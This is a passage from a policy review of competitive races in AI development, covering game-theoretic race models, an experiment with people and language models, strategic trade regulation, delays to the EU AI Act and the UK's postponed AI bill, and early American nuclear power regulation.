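The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent. Gan also assumes that delay is valuable because safety knowledge grows with time. If it did not, a slower pace would only prolong the danger, and neither the laboratories nor anyone setting a common rule would choose it. The model gives a good reason to expect competitors to go faster than they would if they decided together, but a government should not plan around the figure of 69 months.

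In Gan's model, making every laboratory spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent lowers the risk under racing only from 75 to about 54 per cent, because the laboratories respond by putting more into capability as well. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which audits safety but does not limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before. Restraint by a single laboratory also achieves much less in the model than a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful and expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

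The risk of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing laboratories, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign competitors would also get the findings, and a government worried about a rival is unlikely to allow that.

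### When restraint is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests the common assumption that a country would be foolish to slow down unless its rival did so first. It models two states, one ahead of the other by some margin, that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and losing control of the AI can harm a state more than winning would benefit it. A state that judged this harm to be five times as large as the benefit of a safe win would count a 15 per cent risk as a loss of three-quarters of that benefit.

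| Outcome | What the states do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both think that losing control would be so costly that racing gains them nothing |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Both prefer a joint pause, but each fears being the only one to stop |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking |
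| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival's victory outweighs fear of catastrophe, especially when the states are nearly level |

States can sustain a pause more easily when winning would bring a smaller advantage and when they are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more likely because experts and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of how governments weigh that risk against losing to a rival.

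Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race has begun, the threat of catastrophe does not deter competitors, however large the catastrophe. Suppose a country expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system no matter what the country does, with some chance of ruin for both. The country faces the same chance of ruin whether it waits or deploys first, but it might win if it deploys first, so only the prize affects its choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which competitors deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race either, because the winner would still take everything.

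The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival will go ahead regardless and a country's own haste adds nothing to the danger. It matters again if waiting would persuade the rival to slow down, or if two hurried projects are more dangerous than one. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race starts and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether each country can still influence the other, so it matters that they can check each other's conduct.

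A deal can also change what each side stands to lose. Tan suggests making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, or sharing the prize so that second place is worth more. *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency) models a pact in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side needs an outside enforcer as long as both prefer the pact to a race. But when the rewards for leading are high, whether such a pact can hold depends on how far ahead the leader is.

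### When regulation helps and when it hurts

A safety rule can also leave developers worse off as a group. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers either follow safety procedures or skip them to work *s* times as fast. Skipping them brings a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. If the prize is large and close, a group of careless developers finishes *s* times sooner but keeps its gains only with probability 1 − *p*, so the group does better by being careful when *s* × (1 − *p*) is below 1. If careless work is 1.5 times as fast, a safety rule benefits the group only when the risk of a setback is above 33 per cent.

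Individual developers need a stronger reason to be careful, because a careless developer who faces a careful one takes the whole prize. Developers in the model copy whatever has paid off for others, and they settle on careful work only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s), or 78 per cent at the same speed (*s* = 1.5). Regulation therefore helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. At higher risks developers are careful without regulation, and at lower risks requiring care makes them worse off on average. If the prize is very distant, the returns from each step matter more than winning, and encouraging risk-taking would be better in some conditions.

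Han and colleagues base these thresholds on what the developers gain, which leaves out most of the people regulation is supposed to protect. Their result still holds if a setback also hurts other developers in the race, but a regulator has to count the public too, which would justify a rule at a lower risk than 33 per cent. The model is more useful as a warning that the same rule can be essential in one race and pointless in another, depending on how dangerous the technology is and how soon someone seems likely to win.

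### People and language models in a race game

All of these models predict competitors' behaviour from assumptions about what competitors want. To see how people actually behave, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 341 participants online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

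The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance.

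Before collecting the data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but people did not. People's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The main findings need confirmation because they come from analyses the researchers devised after collecting the data. The clearest is that the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

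The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In a simple analysis of position and previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Falling behind was clearly associated with more Unsafe choices only when both players had just chosen Safe, and only if the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 10 per cent group took more or fewer risks than the others.

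The experiment supports one part of the theory, that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another. It cannot show that having an opponent makes people less careful, because every participant had one. It also did not test a shared hazard, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and from 73 to 83 per cent for Google's three Gemini models. People's patterns of play varied widely, whereas most of the models kept to a few. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, which followed no common pattern about half of the time.

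In races with three to five language models, adding players did not consistently raise or lower Unsafe play. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, but the pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as comfortable with risk.

Such models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly predicted a move's effect on the game only 22 per cent of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters could also change how it played. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how companies or governments would act, though it suggests that an organisation's choice of AI model could affect how cautious its automated decisions are.

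### When the government is also racing

Common rules reduce the danger in most of these models, but a national government cannot impose them on competitors abroad. If two countries each held their own laboratories to a single pace, and the countries then behaved like two laboratories in Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe would be 53 per cent. That is below the 75 per cent with three laboratories racing but far above the 6 per cent under a rule that covered everyone. This is only an analogy, since a country may value winning quite differently from a company.

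A government that takes over a race from private companies could make it more dangerous if it values winning much more than they do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, or how much each minds another team winning. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.2 would choose complete safety, while two hostile states with an enmity of 1 would choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50 per cent risk of disaster. So merging companies into a national project may not make the race safer, though these numbers are only illustrative. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a public project could make private competitors more cautious, but they mean one that puts safety before speed.

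A government in a race still has some reasons to protect the public. It has to answer for harm to its citizens, which a company can partly ignore, and an accident could set its programme back. It can accept safety rules that take little time, such as reporting requirements, but rules that could delay a release conflict with its aim of winning the race. That conflict also weakens other kinds of oversight. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that evaluating the risks of an AI system loses much of its value if the developer cannot hold back when the results are bad. A government could keep its testers, and even hire more, but be unwilling to act on what they find.

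Tighter security control could make restraint even harder. A government that hides its laboratories' progress from a rival also prevents the rival from seeing that it has slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this concealment makes a mutual pause harder to maintain. Inspectors with access to secret work could reassure their own government about safety, but they could not reassure the rival unless some of their findings became public or reached foreign inspectors.

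These models also treat a state as a single player with a single aim. They include no legislature that could defund a reckless programme and no court that could order the release of a test result. They can explain why a government might want to drop safety rules in a race, but whether it could do so depends on institutions they leave out.

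## How governments set rules with foreign competitors in view

In race models, whoever arrives first gets an extra reward. But a government may also have reason to weaken its safety rules in ordinary trade, where several firms share a market for years and none wins outright. Economists showed this for pollution in the 1990s, when many people feared that free trade would lower environmental standards.

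*Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade* (Barrett, 1994) showed that a government can gain from weak standards when its industry faces only a few large competitors abroad. Barrett calls a standard weak if cutting pollution a little further would cost less than the damage it would prevent. A government that ignored foreign competitors would tighten the standard until the cost of a further cut equaled the damage prevented.

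A weak standard works as a hidden subsidy. It lowers the home firm's costs, so the firm sells more and the price falls. If firms compete by choosing how much to sell, the foreign rival responds to the lower price by selling less, and some of its profit moves to the home country. Barrett found that an open subsidy for exports or research would do this more efficiently. But trade agreements restrict export subsidies, which leaves lax regulation as a substitute.

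### Two exporters and a third market

Suppose two countries each have one firm, and both firms export to a third country. The price there is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. A strict safety rule raises a firm's cost per unit from 0 to 3. A lax rule leaves that cost at 0 but causes harm *D* to people in the firm's home country.

A firm with unit cost *c*, facing a rival with unit cost *k*, does best by selling (12 − 2*c* + *k*)/3 units, and its profit is the square of that number. If both countries are strict, each firm sells 3 units and earns 9. If both are lax, each sells 4 and earns 16. If only one is lax, its firm sells 5 and earns 25, while the firm under the strict rule sells 2 and earns 4. The table shows what each government gets after subtracting any harm at home.

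| Harm from a lax rule | Both strict | Both lax | Lax against a strict rival | Strict against a lax rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 9 | 16 | 25 | 4 |
| *D* = 10 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| *D* = 14 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| *D* = 18 | 9 | −2 | 7 | 4 |

With a harm of 10, each government does better with a lax rule whatever the other does (15 against 9 if the other is strict, 6 against 4 if the other is lax). Both therefore choose lax rules and end up with 6, though both would have had 9 under strict ones. This race to the bottom occurs whenever *D* is between 7 and 12. An agreement to stay strict would help both countries, but each would be tempted to break it.

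Between 12 and 16, each government does better by choosing the opposite of what its rival chooses, so a government that can commit first will choose lax rules and leave the other to settle for strict ones. Above 16, each government does better with strict rules whatever its rival does. Below 7, both governments choose lax rules and are better off than if both were strict.

Foreign competition is therefore a poor reason to tolerate a severe harm, provided that the government counts the harm in full, which it may not do if some of the victims live abroad. The example also leaves out the buyers in the third country, who pay 4 per unit when both exporters are lax and 6 when both are strict.

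### Why price competition reverses the result

Barrett found that strong standards can be the better choice under other forms of competition, because the result depends on how the rival reacts. In the example, a firm's profit falls from 16 to 4 when its government switches from lax to strict standards and the rival's government stays lax. If the rival had kept selling 4 units, the firm would still have earned 6.25. The rest of the loss occurs because the rival increases its sales to 5 units as the home firm sells less.

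Now suppose the firms sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices. Each firm's unit sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Under lax rules, both charge 4 and earn 32. If a strict rule adds 3 to one firm's unit cost, that firm raises its price to 5.60. The rival can then charge more without losing its customers, so it raises its price to 4.40. The firm under the strict rule earns about 13.5, compared with 12.5 if the rival had kept its price at 4.

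The rule costs the firm a lot. The rival's reaction offsets a little of that loss under price competition but adds to it under quantity competition. A government that accounts for these reactions will therefore set a weaker standard than it otherwise would when firms compete on quantity, and a stricter one when they compete on price. Ulph, in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade*, similarly found that environmental policy is too tough under price competition when governments alone act strategically. If firms also use their research spending to gain an advantage, emission taxes end up too low even under price competition.

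It isn't obvious which kind of competition AI resembles. Developers set prices for models that differ, as in the second example, but they first have to build or rent data centres, which limit how much they can sell. A minister who says that foreign competition requires lighter rules is assuming something about the market that doesn't follow from the theory.

### How strict rules spread abroad

A pollution limit on factories burdens only firms that produce in the country. A rule about the product applies to everyone who sells there, including foreign firms, so it puts domestic firms at much less of a disadvantage.

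California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and its market was too large for carmakers to give up, so they built cars that met the limits. Other states later adopted similar rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Once a company has paid to meet a strict rule, it also has a reason to want its competitors elsewhere to face the same rule.

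The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's version the "Brussels effect", in which companies apply a European rule worldwide because making separate products would cost more. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold cite Apple, which switched its chargers to USB-C everywhere after the EU required it. In Bradford's account, the effect depends on a large market and a regulator with the skill and will to enforce strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and to a product that companies can't cheaply split into a European version and another for everyone else.

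AI meets the last condition only in part. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, but releasing the same model late, or without some features, is easy. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, records a 71-day wait for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in the EU, at a time when it was the highest-ranked model. Software developers in the EU could use it from the first day.

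Lancieri and colleagues treat regulation as a game in which a government moves first and companies then comply, evade the rules or leave the market. They think a Brussels effect is unlikely for AI, because governments see the technology as a matter of security and industrial policy and will insist on their own rules in the areas that matter most to them. Chatham House also finds that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI", and that many countries that might have copied the EU have turned away from hard regulation or towards deals with the United States or China. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission still says the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

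### What happened to pollution and labour standards

*The Environment and Globalization*, Frankel's 2003 survey of the research, found little statistical evidence that openness to trade undermines environmental regulation on average, as the race-to-the-bottom hypothesis predicts. The World Bank reached a similar conclusion in 2019, according to BRINK News' *Upending Conventional Wisdom on Pollution, Trade and the Race to the Bottom*. Emissions from American manufacturing fell between 1990 and 2008, and the Bank rejected the usual explanation that dirty production had simply moved abroad.

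Rules may cost companies less than they suggest, in which case a government gains little by relaxing them. *How can environmental regulation impact markets and trade patterns*, a briefing by the US International Trade Commission, concludes that strict environmental policies have only small overall effects on productivity, which could be positive or negative.

These findings show that standards did not generally fall, but standards might have risen faster without competition. *Stuck in the Mud* (1997) proposed that competition for world markets slows new environmental policy without reversing existing policy, because each government hesitates to move far from its competitors' rules. In 1999 Gareth Porter, a specialist in environmental policy, made a related argument about industrialising countries, asking whether their standards were "stuck at the bottom". If they were, competition does the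 most damage where rules are already weak.

Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found in 2013 that when labour standards fell in some countries, they tended to fall in others too. The connection was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, and strongest among countries whose standards were already low. This suggests that governments lower standards to compete, but does not prove it, because countries can also copy each other or face the same recession. If competition is the cause, a count of new and repealed laws could miss much of its effect.

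AI is a new field with few rules to repeal, so if competition works as *Stuck in the Mud* proposed, its effects should appear as postponed deadlines and bills that never reach a legislature. Europe has postponed a deadline, and a British bill has never reached Parliament.

### The delayed parts of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules according to how risky an AI system is and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The EU amended it in June 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, sets out the new timetable.

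| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| New bans on certain harmful uses | None | December 2026 |

ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the new bans cover non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material. So the amendment postponed some public-safety oversight and added some. It did not change the timetable for frontier models, although these models are central to the international competition.

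The case for delay was partly about competitiveness. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announcement presents the changes as support for companies that have to comply, with the law's main provisions intact. The cost of preparing documents and tests before selling a system is harder for a small European firm to bear than for Google, even under the same rule. Supporters of delay could also point to a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies.

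Late technical standards are another explanation. Companies that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to deliver the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and then another in August. By October 2026 they had published only one. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what an inspector would accept, and the amendment cites this as one reason for the delay. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules.

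The missing standards would have made some delay attractive even without foreign competitors, but not unavoidable, because the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when the standards bodies are late. Chatham House attributes the EU's wider turn towards competitiveness to pressure from industry, a wish for growth and fear of an American backlash. It reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025. This evidence does not separate the effect of foreign competition from that of lobbying.

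The clearest case of governments protecting their own developers came earlier, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully pressed for weaker requirements on foundation models, the large models on which other products depend. According to Lancieri and colleagues, the French company Mistral partly succeeded in steering regulation towards its own interests. The case resembles Barrett's model quite closely, because it involves a few large producers and governments that want one of those producers to be their own.

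Delay may do little for competitiveness. Raposo (2026), who criticizes the Act's demands on high-risk systems, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given Brussels more time, as he writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed the release of any model, and traced most delays to data protection law. A separate proposal to loosen the data rules was still before the European Parliament in July 2026, according to Euronews (2026).

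### Britain's postponed AI bill

In 2024 Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won the election that year, but its government has not introduced a bill to set those rules. Chatham House observes that the government turned to securing American investment and making Britain's business environment more like that of the United States.

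British ministers have kept open the option of further AI regulation while giving several reasons not to use it. *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in September 2026 that the existing framework might not always be sufficient. Soon afterwards the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. The lawyer John Buyers called the copyright claim an overstatement, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit rather than a ban.

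On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that no country could deal with the technology alone. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 6 December, rejecting both an AI law and a legal duty to test models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that the danger was that Britain could lose "access to the frontier models" if it regulated. Reynolds added that much of the race was between the United States and China.

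Reynolds fears that foreign companies will withhold their products, leaving British businesses behind competitors that have them. This motive differs from the one in Barrett's model, because Britain has no frontier developer of its own and so a lax rule would not win it exports. The Labour MP Liam Byrne thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, which is the view behind the California effect. He and Reynolds disagree about whether the British market is valuable enough for companies to accept a testing duty in order to stay.

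GovAI's figures give Reynolds limited support. Of 375 releases between June 2018 and May 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld 7 per cent in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. Companies delayed no public releases in the first five months of 2026, and the more serious interruption came when US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. But Britain had no AI law in those years, and the EU could not yet enforce its rules for general-purpose models, so the figures aren't evidence of how companies would respond to compulsory testing.

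Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, gets early access to American models because the companies agree to provide it. Officials fear that a new regulator could end this access, according to The Guardian, which Constantin cites. Relying on voluntary access therefore gives the companies some influence over whether Britain makes it a legal duty.

Some reasons for waiting have little to do with rivalry. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a debate over whether to delay a frontier AI regulator because safety standards and the science of AI risks are still immature. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that Reynolds also argued that legislation would not eliminate the risks. That is partly true of models that developers abroad publish for anyone to download, but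 much less true of services that companies sell to British customers.

Ministers have been bolder on security. On 19 October the government proposed an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), who opposes it, says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and punish those that refuse. The amendment could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on the developer's model.

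Protecting power supplies from attack is a public-safety aim, so the amendment would provide some of the oversight that Reynolds refused to put in an AI law. But democratic accountability may have suffered. Smith complains that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it, and ministers would settle many of the details in secondary legislation. The Commons considered the bill again on 24 November, and the Lords was due to take it up on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If the clause becomes law and American companies keep releasing their models in Britain, it will be harder to argue that a testing duty would drive them away.

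## American nuclear power, 1946 to 1974

Historians have read the minutes of the meetings where officials made early American nuclear power policy, but AI policy is too recent for that. In *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker (1984) used the internal records of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme until 1975, so they could compare what commissioners told the public with what they told each other. Both worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the AEC's safety duties, but they write that it placed no restrictions on their conclusions.

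### A monopoly that relied on contractors

President Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, after Congress had argued for months about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. The Act gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five commissioners took over from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that had built the first atomic bombs. It also gave the government a monopoly on all fissionable material, such as the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, and on the plants that made it. Everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors had to pass a security investigation. Some of the most conservative politicians in Congress championed the monopoly, though they had spent their careers opposing big government.

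Even at the height of its monopoly on nuclear technology, the government did not employ most of the people who understood it. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission had about 6,700 employees, while its contractors had about 135,000 (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). General Electric ran the plant that made plutonium, and the University of California ran the laboratory that designed the bombs. The commissioners had little choice but to rely on contractors, because hiring all these scientists and engineers directly would have caused long delays.

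Because of secrecy, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each house of Congress, did most of the checking of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and Congress usually passed the bills the committee recommended. This arrangement made very few legislators responsible for democratic accountability, but the committee had more power over its agency than most committees have.

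### The "nuclear power race"

At first, the Soviet threat held civilian nuclear power back. After the United States discovered in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic device, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) concentrated even more on weapons and military reactors. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, had wanted to give private companies a larger role. In 1950, after resigning, he wrote that no Soviet industrial monopoly was "more completely owned by the state" than America's atomic industry.

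By 1953, rivalry with the Soviet Union had also become a reason to develop nuclear power quickly. That October, Commissioner Thomas Murray gave a speech in Chicago about a "nuclear power race", which he said was "no Everest-climbing, kudos-providing contest". Chet Holifield, a California congressman on the Joint Committee, said the United States would "not take second place". Officials worried about Britain too, even though it was an ally, because its progress threatened American prestige.

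Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the urgency to develop nuclear power in the United States came mainly from concern about international prestige and leadership, and a wish to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. The country had enough electricity, and its own need for nuclear power seemed at least a generation away, although a presidential commission had warned in 1952 that world shortages of fossil fuels might become serious as early as 1975.

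Murray had other motives too, according to Time's report of the speech. He wanted support for a full-scale reactor that the AEC had decided to build, and complained that too many people answered warnings about the race with "So what?" After years of discussions, he believed that companies would not develop nuclear power unless the government paid. He also feared that foreign suppliers would stop selling the uranium that American weapons required. Time reported that Belgium and South Africa, two large producers, were demanding knowledge of how to build nuclear power plants in exchange for their ore. The race was therefore partly a competition for the loyalty of other countries, and some of them used it to bargain.

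### One agency with three jobs

The 1954 Act, which President Eisenhower signed on 30 August, required the AEC to make weapons, promote the new private industry and protect the public from its hazards. The Joint Committee had gone through the bill line by line and argued about patents, the ownership of nuclear material and the powers of the AEC's chairman, but Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of health and safety. The committee's lawyer copied the licensing provisions almost word for word from a 1934 communications law, and Congress left the AEC to work out the safety standards.

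The AEC then had to regulate power reactors when almost none had been built. Its staff did not know, for example, how well metals would withstand years of stress inside a reactor. They judged each application separately and gave permission in two steps. A company could start building once the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate at its site without undue risk to the public. The company could answer the remaining safety questions during construction, before applying for a licence to operate.

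In 1955 AEC Commissioner Willard Libby warned that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Many AEC officials agreed, though they knew that a serious accident could destroy the industry. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC considered promoting nuclear power more urgent than safety, but not more important. Officials found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors.

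There was good reason to doubt that companies would build reactors, because nuclear plants would cost much more than coal plants and nobody expected quick profits. The AEC offered to do research in its own laboratories and to waive charges for the use of its fuel for seven years. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for reactors, more than the AEC had expected.

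In 1956 two Democrats, Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, proposed six government reactors, each with a different design, to advance nuclear power "at the maximum possible rate". The House narrowly rejected their bill in July, and Eisenhower told Republican leaders that he would have vetoed it. But the AEC now had to prove that private companies could develop nuclear power.

### A breeder reactor near Detroit

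In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a fast breeder reactor. The site, Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, was about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Most reactors use a material such as water to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast breeder does not slow them, and it uses spare neutrons to turn a common form of uranium into plutonium, so it can produce at least as much fuel as it consumes. The company planned to cool its reactor with liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

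Two months earlier, a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho had partly melted. Researchers had reduced the flow of coolant to study how the reactor behaved, and because of a misunderstanding, the operator began shutting it down by a slow method instead of a fast one. The incident lasted about two seconds. The researchers had known a meltdown was possible, but they could not fully explain why the reaction had become unstable.

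The AEC sent the company's application to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. On 6 June the panel replied that it had seen no evidence that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but that it had "insufficient information" to assure the AEC that the reactor could operate there "without public hazard". It wanted an explanation of the Idaho instability and better evidence that the containment, the sealed steel building around the reactor, would hold after a meltdown. It also asked the AEC to put more effort into a second, larger experimental breeder, due to start running in 1959.

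The experts disagreed about whether the experiments they recommended would settle these doubts. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the panel's work on breeders, put his confidence at about 95 per cent and some colleagues' at as low as 50 per cent. Brooks thought the panel should take the most cautious view of the danger. The commissioners could then decide how much risk to accept, given "the national importance of the program".

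The panel's doubts became public during an argument about how quickly the United States was developing nuclear power. On 28 June Clarence Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, complained that the AEC had no programme to keep the country ahead of others. He also doubted that the Detroit company would build its reactor in the foreseeable future. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant a permit. The next day Murray, who wanted more money for research, read the panel's conclusions aloud to Cannon's subcommittee.

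The Joint Committee demanded the full report. The AEC sent it but asked the committee to keep it confidential, and the committee returned it. The AEC also refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan, although its head of licensing, Harold Price, had already given the applicant company a copy in mid-June. The report contained no military secrets. The AEC said publishing internal advice would make its advisers less independent, but this did not explain why it shared the advice with the company but not the governor.

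The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the panel, and the company promised to run many of the recommended tests. In early August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the commission would not ordinarily grant a permit before it was satisfied about safety. But he thought that the chances of solving the problems were very good and that waiting "might delay a very important program".

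### How Congress opened the process

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, a reference to the secretive court of the English kings. Holifield called Strauss's conduct "reckless and arrogant". Both men had been pressing the AEC to develop reactors faster to win the race, but they still demanded more scrutiny.

Anderson considered giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies. The committee's staff advised against it, mainly because they thought qualified people would be hard to recruit for a purely regulatory body. He instead proposed three smaller reforms, which would give the safety panel a permanent basis in law, require the AEC to publish the panel's reports on licence applications, and require a public hearing on every reactor application.

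The AEC opposed all three reforms, but Anderson attached them to a bill that the agency badly wanted. Private insurers would cover each reactor for no more than $60 million, which seemed too little for a severe accident. A General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a reactor it was building unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover, a figure that Anderson chose rather arbitrarily, and included the three reforms. The industry needed this cover, and Congress used that need to obtain more open regulation. This resembles the bargains that Tilly described, except that the legislature provided support to companies instead of to a king.

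### Five years of litigation and a meltdown

On 31 August 1956, three trade unions with many members in the area asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. They were worried about safety, but they also supported publicly owned power and opposed the AEC's reliance on large private utilities. Anderson had suggested to Walter Reuther, the leader of the car workers' union, that the union intervene.

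The AEC agreed to a hearing, its first on the safety of a reactor, but let construction continue. It also declassified, in whole or in part, 58 of the 73 documents the unions requested. But Price warned the AEC's consultants that they might break the law if they testified voluntarily, and no nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions. Halfway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help. The Joint Committee refused to authorise the money and put funds into the AEC's own breeder research instead.

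The AEC upheld the permit in its final decision in May 1959. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled the permit illegal, because the AEC had not made as firm a finding of safety as the law required before construction. A year later the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. It held that the AEC could postpone its definitive judgement on safety until the company applied to operate the reactor, and that Congress had accepted this practice by letting it continue. In dissent, Justice William Douglas argued that once a company has spent millions on a plant, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The ruling left the question of whether the reactor was safe to the AEC, which had a contract to support the project.

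Part of the finished reactor's fuel melted on 5 October 1966, after a piece of zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of sodium coolant. Operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

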